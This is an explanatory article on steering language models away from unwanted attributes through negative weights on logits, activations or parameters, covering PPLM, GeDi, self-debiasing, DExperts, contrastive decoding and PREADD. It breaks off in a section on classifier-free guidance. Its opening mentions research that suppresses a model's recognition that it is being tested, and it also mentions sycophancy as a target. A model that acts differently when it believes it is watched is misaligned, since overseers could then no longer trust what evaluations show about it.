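# Suppressing behaviours in language models by giving attributes negative weights

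## Adjusting a language model's output, and what a negative weight does

Negative weighting is a family of methods for suppressing a behaviour in a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To suppress insults, an operator works out how insulting text differs from ordinary text in the model's output scores or internal numbers, then adds a multiple of that difference, called the weight, to the model's computation. A positive weight makes the text more insulting, and a negative weight makes it less so. Researchers have tried negative weights on toxic language, on sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts) and, more recently, on a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The use of negative weights on output scores dates back to 2019, and their use inside the network dates back to 2022.

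### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the dominant design, the transformer, as a running total: every layer reads the vector at each position and adds something to it. One part of the layer, attention, draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. Another part, the feed-forward block, transforms the result one position at a time. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a layer's work in one line:

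h(after) = h(before) + attention output + feed-forward output

A model's activations are the vectors it computes while processing a text. They exist only during that processing, and they differ from text to text. The model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay the same for every text. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 688 billion parameters, 61 layers and a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens for one large South Korean model.

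After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix of parameters and gets a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

where the sum runs over all tokens u. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The program then samples: it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

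Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the number cancels in the division. Adding δ to one token's logit multiplies its probability relative to every other token's by exp(δ). An, Park and colleagues (2026) used this in a simple method, described in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*. They counted which tokens are unusually common in text of a given reading level, then added a constant to those tokens' logits if they were already among the model's likely candidates. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy peaked at a constant of 1.5, which makes a token about 4.5 times as likely relative to tokens without the added constant.

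### Three places to intervene

The output logits are the first place an operator can make an adjustment. Adjusting them requires the least access, since the operator needs only the scores the model outputs. But as An and colleagues point out, the adjustment usually comes from a second model, which somebody has to train and run.

The operator can also change the model's activations by adding a vector to the running total at some layer, or subtracting one. The remaining layers then work from the altered numbers. A vector tied to a behaviour and used this way is called a steering vector. This method requires access to the model's internals and a choice of layer and direction, and it can damage fluency or reasoning. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a vector added at the final layer passes through a single matrix and shifts each token's logit by a fixed amount. A vector added at a middle layer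 passes through all the later layers first, so its effect on any one token is much harder to predict.

An operator can also change the model's parameters once, before it writes anything, as in ordinary further training (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning requires data and computation, and the resulting changes apply only to that model.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats parameter editing and activation steering as changes to the same basic operation inside a layer, which multiplies an incoming vector h by a matrix of parameters W and adds a fixed vector b. Editing the parameters replaces W with W + mΔW, while steering replaces b with b + mΔb. Both methods shift the layer's output by a vector times a signed coefficient m, so one can vary m from negative to positive and compare them on the same axis.

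Xu and colleagues did this with two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured how strongly the output favoured a concept and, separately, how useful it was, meaning how far it stayed coherent and on task. Near m = 0, the preference for the concept changed in proportion to m on a log-odds scale; further out, it flattened. Usefulness peaked near m = 0 and declined in both directions, so pushing a model away from a concept reduces quality much as pushing it towards one does. But their measure of usefulness is narrow, because it counts only the total probability the model gives to two prepared answers, one for the concept and one against. A model that shifted to a good third answer would score lower, so the curve's shape is better evidence than its exact height.

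### Subtracting logits divides probabilities

In this literature, an attribute is any property of text that an operator can strengthen or weaken, such as toxicity, formality or childishness. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) give each attribute a coefficient λ. A positive coefficient biases the text towards the attribute, and a negative one, called a negative weight, biases it away. The size of the weight is its strength. In their example, a model told to write for children produced a fairy tale about a brave little princess who rode a unicorn and outwitted a dragon. The story was suitable for a child but clearly sounded as if an adult had written it. When they subtracted 0.6 times the scores of a model told to write for adults, the unicorn "pooped ice cream". Other papers write the strength as α and scale it differently,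 so a 0.6 in one formula and a 2 in another are not directly comparable.

The simplest case needs two models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, take a base model with logits z and a model that they trained on toxic comments, with logits z⁻. In one version of their method the new logits are

(1 + α)z − αz⁻, which is the same as z + α(z − z⁻)

A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that all tokens share, and softmax ignores the constant. So subtracting logits amounts to subtracting log-probabilities, and subtracting logarithms means dividing:

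new P(v) ∝ P(v) × (P(v) / P⁻(v))^α

Each token keeps its base probability, times a factor that compares the base model with the toxic one. (The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; the products still need rescaling so that they add up to one.)

Suppose the next token can only be "idiot", "person" or "banana". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01, and the toxic model gives 0.80, 0.199 and 0.001. At α = 1, we multiply each base probability by its ratio to the toxic probability, which gives 0.30 × 0.375 = 0.1125, 0.69 × 3.47 = 2.39, and 0.01 × 10 = 0.10. Dividing each product by their sum, about 2.6, gives the probabilities in the fifth column.

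| Token | Base | Toxic | Base ÷ toxic | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.04 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| person | 0.69 | 0.199 | 3.47 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| banana | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The insult nearly vanishes, as intended. But "banana" rises elevenfold by α = 2, and by α = 4 it is as likely as "person". This has nothing to do with politeness. The toxic model gave "banana" an even smaller probability than the base model did, and the formula adjusts each token using only the ratio of the two probabilities. Both are tiny, and a model's estimates for tokens that rarely occur are rough, so a tenfold gap between them may mean very little. A real vocabulary contains a great many such tokens, so most methods of this type add a plausibility threshold, which bars tokens to which the base model gives very low probability,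 whatever the adjustment does to them.

The formula's extra weight on the base model, 1 + α instead of 1, also affects the result. Without it, setting α = 1 would divide the base probability by the toxic one, and "banana" would come out at 0.72.

### Scoring toxicity and fluency

Two quantities change at once in the example, and experiments need to measure both. To measure toxicity, researchers feed the output to an automatic classifier, a program trained on human judgements of comments. Liu and colleagues used the standard classifier, Perspective API, which is a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a score between 0 and 1. They generated 25 continuations for each prompt and recorded the highest score and whether any continuation reached 0.5. This test is strict because a single toxic continuation can determine the result. If "idiot" has a probability of 0.04, the chance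 of seeing it at least once in 25 draws is about two in three. At α = 2, where its probability is 0.005, that chance falls to roughly 11%. Because even small remaining probabilities affect the result, researchers are tempted to use large strengths.

There are reasons to doubt the scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to drive people out of a discussion, but the score does not correspond to severity or to the share of human raters who would object. The classifier scores a short text without its context, and in Jigsaw's early tests it marked "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, with a later version,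 the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Two toxicity figures from different years may therefore differ because the classifier changed. Researchers can check this only until December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which reflects how improbable a text is under a model, often a larger one than the model that wrote it. A token's surprise, in bits, is −log₂ of its probability. Under the base model above, "person" has a surprise of about half a bit and "banana" 6.6 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise per token, so a perplexity of 25 corresponds to a choice among 25 equally likely tokens at every step. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, although repetitive text can also have very low perplexity.

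### Why not simply tell the model?

Dekoninck and colleagues give two reasons to adjust a model's output rather than rely only on a prompt instruction such as "do not insult anyone". Words are an imprecise way to specify how much of an attribute one wants. Naming something in order to forbid it may also bring it up. For example, "do not mention cats" can make the model more likely to mention cats.

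*Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) tested models on negated instructions and found that increasing model size did little to help. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) set up conversations that lead naturally to some topic and measured how often a model raised it, with and without an instruction to avoid it. With the instruction, the rate rose from 33% to 36% for OpenHermes-7B, so the instruction didn't help and may have done slight harm. The rate fell from 33% to 25% for Llama-2-13B-Chat and from 33% to 13% for GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison.

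In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of the forbidden word in nine open models. It was highest just after the instruction, though GPT-OSS-20B was an exception. Their baseline was the same prompt followed by a long stretch of filler text, so some of the effect may come from the word having appeared recently rather than from the ban.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and forbade the natural answer to each. The model broke the ban more often when that answer had been more likely to begin with. It did so in 5% of samples when it would otherwise have given the answer less than a fifth of the time, and in 44% when it would have given it at least four-fifths of the time. Naming the word sometimes made it more likely, as Dekoninck and colleagues worried it would. This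 happened in 27% of the failures, but also in 13% of the successes. More often, the failed instructions lowered the word's probability by too little. Among the questions with the most obvious answers, the instruction cut the probability from 0.93 to 0.22 where it worked, and only from 0.94 to 0.86 where it failed. Rana traced the difference to the last six of the model's 28 layers. The study covers one small model answering in single words, and longer text may behave differently.

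Newer models, and models that write out their reasoning before they answer, do much better. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 cards from the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain others. Gemma-3-4b followed the rules on 34.0% of cards when it did not know which words were forbidden, and on 91.2% when the prompt listed them. GPT-OSS-20B followed them on 97.4% with reasoning and 72.2% without. The most extreme negative adjustment is to set the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so that the model cannot produce them. With this adjustment, Gemma followed the rules on 98.5% of cards. Subtracting the forbidden concepts from its activations, with no list in the prompt, achieved only 55.7%.

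A plain instruction to avoid a short list of words now works most of the time, and banning their tokens almost always works. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still recommends positive instructions over prohibitions for controlling formatting. Attributes such as toxicity or sycophancy are harder for an operator to suppress because no list of tokens exists for them. A sentence can be vicious without containing a rude word, so subtracting that quality first requires a way to recognise it.

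## Classifiers and anti-experts, 2019 to 2021

A classifier is the obvious tool for recognising toxicity, and its score can serve as the probability that a text is toxic. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers found several ways to use such estimates when a language model chooses each next token. They started with ordinary classifiers and ended with pairs of language models, adding the outputs of one and subtracting those of the other.

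### Bayes' rule with an adjustable strength

Let P(x) be the probability that a model writes the text x, and P(a | x) the probability that x has the attribute a. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, then gives the probability of x among texts that have the attribute:

P(x | a) ∝ P(x) × P(a | x)

So an operator can take the model's ordinary probabilities, multiply them by a classifier's, and leave the model itself alone. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, describe the methods of this period as variations on that rule, with the classifier's term raised to a power λ:

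P(x | a) ∝ P(x) × P(a | x)^λ

At λ = 0 the classifier has no effect, at λ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and values above 1 exaggerate the attribute.

To suppress toxicity with this formula, one can either let a stand for "not toxic" and keep λ positive, or let a stand for "toxic" and make λ negative. The two choices are not equivalent. Suppose one continuation has a 1% chance of being toxic and another 0.1%. Multiplying by the chance of being non-toxic gives factors of 0.99 and 0.999, which are almost the same. Dividing by the chance of being toxic gives the second continuation a tenfold advantage, although both are very likely harmless.

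Speed is a problem in either case. The model generates one token at a time, so an ordinary classifier would have to score the text once for every possible next token, or tens of thousands of times per step.

### PPLM: following a classifier's gradient

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, avoided this by changing the model's activations instead of scoring its candidates. Their method, PPLM, uses a classifier with a single layer and about 1,000 parameters per attribute, which reads the activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It relies on the gradient, a list of how much the classifier's score would change if each activation changed slightly. For every new token, the program does the following:

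1. It runs the language model on the text so far and scores the result with the classifier.
2. It computes the gradient of that score with respect to the vectors that the attention layers have stored for earlier tokens.
3. It moves those vectors a small step along the gradient, or against it if the attribute is unwanted, and repeats this three to ten times.
4. It recomputes the logits from the altered vectors and samples a token.

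Without constraints, the procedure soon finds activations that score well on the classifier but produce nonsense. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalised changes that moved the output probabilities far from the originals. They also blended the altered probabilities with the originals before sampling.

*Plug and Play Language Models* reports testing PPLM on strings of text that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

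Later tests of PPLM gave conflicting results. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier results on non-toxic prompts in which PPLM cut GPT-2's average maximum toxicity (the worst score in 25 continuations, averaged over prompts) from 0.51 to 0.32. Liu and colleagues retrained the classifier for a larger GPT-2 and found that toxicity fell only from 0.527 to 0.520. They had chosen the settings using just twenty prompts, because PPLM took 25 seconds to write a 20-token continuation that the unaltered model wrote in a tenth of a second. The results may differ because PPLM is sensitive to settings that are slow to tune.

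### GeDi: scoring every token at once

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, got the classifier's judgement from a second, smaller language model. They trained it on comments with a label in front of each, "toxic" or "non-toxic", so that it learned to predict either type of text depending on the label. At each step they run this guide twice, once per label. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and Bayes' rule turns the two lists into a classification of every candidate. If the two classes are equally common,

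P(non-toxic | x) = P(x | non-toxic) / (P(x | non-toxic) + P(x | toxic))

GeDi then multiplies the main model's probability for each token by this number raised to a power ω, and removes tokens that score too low. With a guide of 345 million parameters and a main model of 1.5 billion, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the main model alone and 3.1 for PPLM.

Comparing two labels also cancels what they have in common. Krause and colleagues trained one guide on film reviews to control whether text was positive or negative. Such a guide gives "cinematic" a high probability under both labels, so the word gets no advantage. Human raters thought that 55% to 61% of continuations of book chapters resembled film reviews when guides of this type wrote them directly, with the label set to positive, compared with 2% when the same guides only steered the larger model.

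For toxicity, raters scored 100 samples per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). The average fell from 1.45 to 1.17 with one guide and to 1.13 with another, and neither guide lowered the rated quality of the writing. But in these tests the program always chose the most likely token. When Liu and colleagues sampled at random, as is more usual, GeDi's perplexity was 60, against 25 for the unaltered model. They used the recommended exponent, ω = 30. With that exponent, a token with a 99% chance of being non-toxic gains a factor of about 3.4 over one with a 95% chance, so the guide strongly affects the choice even among harmless words.

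### Self-debiasing: the model as its own guide

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) used no second model. They gave GPT-2 XL the prompt twice, once unchanged and once after a sentence stating that the text contains, for example, a threat. If a token was more likely after the added sentence, they multiplied its original probability by e^(λΔ), where Δ is the original probability minus the probability after the added sentence, and is therefore negative. They left all other tokens alone, apart from the final rescaling, so no token gained probability merely because a bad text would be unlikely to contain it.

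The penalty depends on the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio. At λ = 10, a word whose probability rises from 0.30 to 0.80 keeps less than 1% of its original probability, while one that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 keeps 91%, even though the announcement made it ten times as likely. The method therefore penalises rare words only lightly, including rare insults.

On 1,225 prompts chosen because they often lead to toxic text, self-debiasing at λ = 10 lowered the average rate of six unwanted attributes from 39.4% to 28.8%, with almost no change in perplexity on ordinary text. At λ = 100 the rate fell to 17.6%, but perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.4. Human raters found the attributes about half as often as the automatic classifier did, but in their ratings, too, self-debiasing at λ = 100 halved the rate.

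Schick and colleagues argue against announcing that the text is *not* racist and using the result directly, because models of the time handled negation badly. They also point out that people rarely say this about a sentence on the weather, so the announcement itself makes race a likelier topic.

### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

Liu and colleagues' DExperts dispenses with the classification step and combines the logits of three language models directly. The base model is the one to be controlled. The expert is a model fine-tuned on wanted text, and the anti-expert is a model fine-tuned on unwanted text. If their logits are z, z⁺ and z⁻, the new probabilities are

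softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Since subtracting logits means dividing probabilities, this is the same as

new P(v) ∝ P(v) × (P⁺(v) / P⁻(v))^α

Researchers call such a formula a product of experts because it multiplies the probabilities from several models instead of averaging them. To score well, a token needs a reasonable probability from the base model and a higher probability from the expert than from the anti-expert. Proxy tuning (2024) uses the same formula for other purposes.

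By Bayes' rule, if the expert and anti-expert were perfect models of non-toxic and toxic text, the ratio P⁺/P⁻ would be proportional to the odds that the text is non-toxic. GeDi multiplies each token's probability by a probability, which cannot exceed 1, while DExperts multiplies it by odds, which have no upper limit, so DExperts can raise the probability of a very unlikely token by a large factor.

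Liu and colleagues deal with this by truncating the list of candidates first. They rank the tokens by the base model's probability and keep the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities total at least 90%. They set the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, and only then add α(z⁺ − z⁻). Many programs truncate this way just before sampling, but truncating after the adjustment could let an absurd token into the set. Truncating first would have excluded "banana" in the earlier three-token example. However, if all the base model's likely tokens lead towards abuse, DExperts can only shift probability among them.

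The toxicity experiment used public comments that human annotators had rated. The anti-expert was trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator called toxic. The base model, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with α = 2.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
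|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unaltered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 0.518 | 33 | 0.86 |
| Expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 41 | 0.86 |
| Further training on clean web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32 | 0.84 |

The third column gives the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic. Diversity is the number of different three-word sequences divided by the length of the text, so a low figure means the text is repetitive. DExperts had the lowest toxicity and reduced fluency much less than GeDi did. Generating text with the expert alone barely helped, so most of the benefit comes from the contrast between the two fine-tuned models.

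Human raters noticed a smaller difference than the table shows. In side-by-side comparisons on 120 prompts, they chose DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than they chose plain GPT-2, and they found the two equally fluent. This is consistent with the table because the automatic measure is based on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas the raters saw randomly chosen ones, and most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless.

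The method needed little data. Fine-tuning on about 650 comments, which took three minutes on one graphics card, reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. The expert and anti-expert could also be much smaller than GPT-2 Large. A pair with 124 million parameters each reduced toxicity to 0.302, though at a perplexity of 38.

Liu and colleagues also did not need access to the base model's parameters. They applied the same expert and anti-expert to GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered only through an online service that returned log-probabilities for just the 100 most likely tokens. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293. The models do have to share a vocabulary, because the formula adds their scores token by token.

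### With only an anti-expert

Suppose an operator has examples of bad text and none of good text. Liu and colleagues tested this case by using the base model as its own expert. Replacing z⁺ with z gives the formula behind the three-token example:

softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

This is the purest form of negative weighting, and it is in effect Bayes' rule with a negative λ. If the anti-expert perfectly modelled the toxic part of the base model's output, P⁻/P would be proportional to the probability that the text is toxic, and the formula would divide by that probability raised to the power α.

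Its toxicity score of 0.352 was slightly better than those of GeDi and every other earlier method in the table. But perplexity doubled to 52, and diversity fell from 0.85 to 0.73, the largest drop of any method tested.

The anti-expert alone did much worse on sentiment. Liu and colleagues trained one model on positive film reviews and one on negative reviews, then took 2,500 prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative. Subtracting the negative model produced positive text only 4% of the time. Adding the positive model as well raised this to 36%. The full version ran at a higher strength, 3.2 instead of 2, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because the two versions were equally fluent, each with a perplexity of 46.

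The reason is that subtraction specifies what to avoid and leaves open what to write instead. Take a complaint about a hotel that ends "and the staff were". Suppose the three models give these probabilities to two possible next words (the numbers are invented):

| | Base model | Negative model | Positive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| friendly | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

If these are the only candidates, "friendly" starts with a probability of 8%. Subtracting the negative model at α = 2 raises it to 24%. The contrast is weak because the base model and the negative model both assign a high probability to a complaint. Using the positive model as the expert raises the probability of "friendly" to 86%.

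A line of algebra shows what else goes wrong:

z − z⁻ = (z⁺ − z⁻) + (z − z⁺)

The left side is the adjustment without an expert. The first term on the right is the full DExperts adjustment, and the second pushes the text away from the expert. The second term contains every difference between the base model and a model trained on good text from the same source. An anti-expert trained on internet comments learns their length, spelling and subject matter as well as their abuse. An expert trained on similar comments cancels the shared features, as the second label does in GeDi. Without an expert, the formula subtracts them too, which makes the text less fluent.

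Toxicity is an easier case than sentiment because most ordinary text is already non-toxic. Removing insults usually leaves acceptable text, but removing negative sentiment from a bad review may leave only a neutral one.

### Later attempts to reduce the cost

Gu and colleagues traced part of the loss of fluency to using the same strength at every position. In one of their examples, PPLM was set to generate text about military matters after the words "The potato". The base model's likely next words included "vegetables" and "crops", but the classifier still shifted the output towards the military topic, and the resulting text called the potato "one of the world's first war weapons". Gu and colleagues proposed multiplying the strength by a measure of how likely words related to the attribute already are under the base model, so that the adjustment is strong where such words fit and weak elsewhere.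 They tested this by generating positive text from two negative openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". The increase in perplexity for each gain in positivity fell by about half for DExperts, and GeDi and PPLM improved by similar proportions.

An anti-expert can also work better on its own than it did in 2021. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, made two changes in a method called DetoxiGen. Their anti-expert is the base model itself with 100 artificial tokens in front of the prompt, whose vectors they trained on toxic comments. All other parameters are the same, so the two models differ in fewer irrelevant ways. They also subtract probabilities instead of logits:

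new P = P + α(P − P⁻)

Negative results become zero, and the rest are rescaled. At the chosen strength, α = 5, this removes any token to which the anti-expert gives at least 1.2 times the base model's probability. Before rescaling, no token's probability can increase more than sixfold, whereas subtracting logits has no such limit.

With GPT-2 Large, DetoxiGen reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.254 at a perplexity of 27.5, compared with 0.314 and 32.4 for DExperts. The margin is doubtful because the DExperts figures are identical to those Liu and colleagues published three years earlier, and the classifier that produces the scores changes over time. But the method clearly has an effect, since toxicity fell from 0.499 to 0.254 in Niu and colleagues' own validation runs. It also reduced toxicity from 0.370 to 0.241 on Llama-2-7B, a newer model.

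Niu and colleagues found that an anti-expert reduced toxicity more when it shared the base model's parameters. With GPT-2 XL as the base model, toxicity was 0.278 when the anti-expert was built on GPT-2 XL itself and 0.352 when it was built on the smallest GPT-2. This weakens one attraction of the original idea, that a small model could steer a large one with little compute. In DExperts the expert and anti-expert are both small, so the effects of their size largely cancel. Niu and colleagues tested only toxicity, so their results don't show whether a better anti-expert could turn a negative review into a positive one.

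DExperts has transferred unevenly to newer models. *UniDetox* (2025) tested it on OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, and DExperts' results varied more from model to model than those of a rival method that trains models on specially generated text.

### Harm to minority dialects

All these methods learn toxicity from labelled examples, and the labels are biased. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) examined the consequences for African-American English and for text that mentions minorities. They applied four methods to a medium-sized GPT-2: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text, and filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic. They then measured perplexity on harmless, human-written tweets. Higher perplexity means the model is worse at predicting such language.

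PPLM doubled perplexity on tweets in the English typical of white Americans and multiplied it by 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The gap grew as detoxification was strengthened. Unaltered GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on matching tweets in white Americans' English, and this ratio climbed to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's exponent. Human raters also noticed the damage. When a prompt was in African-American English, the detoxified models tended to change the subject, and some of GeDi's output was gibberish.

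Xu and colleagues give two causes. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear unusually often in the toxic examples. A model trained on these labels learns to associate the dialect and the names with toxicity, and the adjustment pushes the text away from both.

They did not test DExperts, but it probably has the same problem. Liu and colleagues trained their expert and anti-expert on the same collection of comments, and the formula does not distinguish insults from words that merely tend to appear near them. Niu and colleagues also used the toxic part of that collection.

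Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, found a similar pattern, mainly in models trained from the start on filtered text. They tested PPLM only for its effect on toxicity. The strictest filter removed 78% of the training documents. The resulting model was worse at predicting every type of text, but the decline was larger for African-American English than for white Americans' English, and larger for sentences about actresses than for sentences about actors. Among the ethnic groups in the test, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

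They also asked people to check the toxicity scores, and on average the raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic. But after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that the classifier still scored above 0.75 were false positives. Among the continuations from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Once toxicity is low, a method can therefore improve its score further by avoiding the subject of gay people, and a slightly lower score, such as 0.115 for DetoxiGen compared with 0.128 for DExperts, may not mean less abuse.

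## Subtracting a prompt or a weaker model, from 2022

DExperts needs two extra models fine-tuned on labelled comments. From 2022, researchers replaced the trained anti-expert with a model that operators already had, either a smaller one from the same family or the base model with a different prompt. Schick and colleagues had moved towards this with self-debiasing, which penalises tokens that become more likely after a prompt announcing undesirable text. The newer methods are simple because they subtract logits directly, but at high strengths they keep pushing the text away from an attribute it no longer has.

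### A smaller model as the anti-expert

Large language models repeat themselves and wander off the topic, and small ones do so more often. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, therefore used the small model as a guide to what the large one should avoid. They score each candidate token by the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

score(v) = log P_large(v) − log P_small(v)

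In their example, the large model tends to repeat "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" from earlier in the text, and gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. The small model tends to repeat even more, so after the subtraction "1961" scores much higher than the repeated words.

Li and colleagues paired the 13-billion-parameter OPT model with a version about a hundred times smaller, and GPT-2 XL with the smallest GPT-2. Their method, contrastive decoding, searches for the continuation with the highest total score. They compared it with nucleus sampling, which here draws at random from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Across news, Wikipedia and stories, human raters on average judged contrastive decoding more coherent 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, and more fluent 1.4 times as often. For stories written by GPT-2 XL, however, they judged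 nucleus sampling more fluent, by 49% to 40%.

Text improved as the size gap between the large model and the anti-expert grew, but it got worse when Li and colleagues subtracted a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Few of a trigram model's many errors are ones the large model is prone to. The method also failed at summarisation, where the small model's first choice is usually good and subtracting it does harm.

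Contrastive decoding gives the large model's logits no extra weight. "Banana" reaches 0.72 in this version of the three-token example, so the method depends heavily on its plausibility threshold. Many later versions use (1 + β) times the stronger model's logits minus β times the weaker model's. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) traces this form to context-aware decoding, and *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) combines it with the threshold.

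### The same model with an unwanted prompt

A small model does not represent any attribute that an operator could name. To suppress toxicity, the operator has to subtract the logits of a model that tends to produce toxic text, and a prompt can give a model that tendency.

In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) replaced GeDi's two labels with two passages of text, one made up of polite sentences and the other of racist, sexist and vulgar ones. They ran GPT-2 three times per token, once on the plain text and once with each passage placed before it, then weighted each token's ordinary probability as GeDi does. The passages were long and slow to process, so the researchers trained short strings of artificial tokens to have the same effect. A single artificial token was enough to reduce toxicity, often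 with more fluent results than the full passage.

Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, used one added prompt and plain subtraction. They put a sentence in front of the text, such as "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes", and measured how much it changed each token's log-probability:

d(v) = log P(v | sentence and text) − log P(v | text)

The new logit is log P(v | text) + αd(v). Setting α = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and a larger α exaggerates the prompt's effect. A negative α pushes the text away from what the prompt describes.

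Pei and colleagues tested α = −1 on OPT-6.7B with the 1,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Average toxicity fell from 0.375 to 0.299. Human raters judged 44% of the continuations toxic, down from 56%, and their ratings showed no significant loss of fluency. Telling the model that the text "does not" contain toxic content raised average toxicity to 0.441. OPT-6.7B was not trained to follow instructions, so this result is weak evidence about newer chat models, but it shows that a prompted model can work as an anti-expert even when the same model cannot follow an instruction to avoid the behaviour.

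In the second test, Pei and colleagues gave the model sentences about 40 occupations and measured how far the probability of a female pronoun lay from one half. The average distance fell from 0.201 to 0.157. However, the probability of a female pronoun rose for 33 of the 40 occupations, regardless of the stereotype. For mechanics it rose from 0.28 to 0.51, which is the desired effect, but it also moved further from one half for hairdressers (0.70 to 0.75) and salespeople (0.48 to 0.68). Subtracting "stereotypes" mostly made female pronouns more likely, and this improved the average because the model had initially given them too little probability overall.

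Larger strengths brought diminishing returns:

| α | Toxicity | Perplexity | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 0.375 | 63 | 0.201 |
| −0.5 | 0.329 | 61 | 0.179 |
| −1 | 0.299 | 69 | 0.157 |
| −1.5 | 0.272 | 74 | 0.149 |
| −2 | 0.274 | 83 | 0.150 |
| −3 | 0.236 | 97 | 0.158 |
| −5 | 0.213 | 198 | 0.164 |

As the weight goes from −3 to −5, toxicity falls by a tenth and perplexity doubles. Gender bias is lowest at a weight of −1.5 and rises again as the weight becomes more negative. Pei and colleagues attribute this to "nonsensical" tokens whose logits the adjustment raises. They recommend removing unlikely tokens before the adjustment, which they had not done in these runs.

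### Negative prompts and classifier-free guidance

People who generate images with AI had been using much the same formula for some time. Alongside a description of the picture they want, they type a negative prompt, such as "bad hands", and the program steers away from it. The underlying technique is classifier-free guidance, so named because it replaces a separate classifier with a second run of the same model. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, brought it to language models. If c is the wanted prompt and n the negative one, the new logits are

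log P(v | n) + γ(log P(v | c) − log P(v | n))

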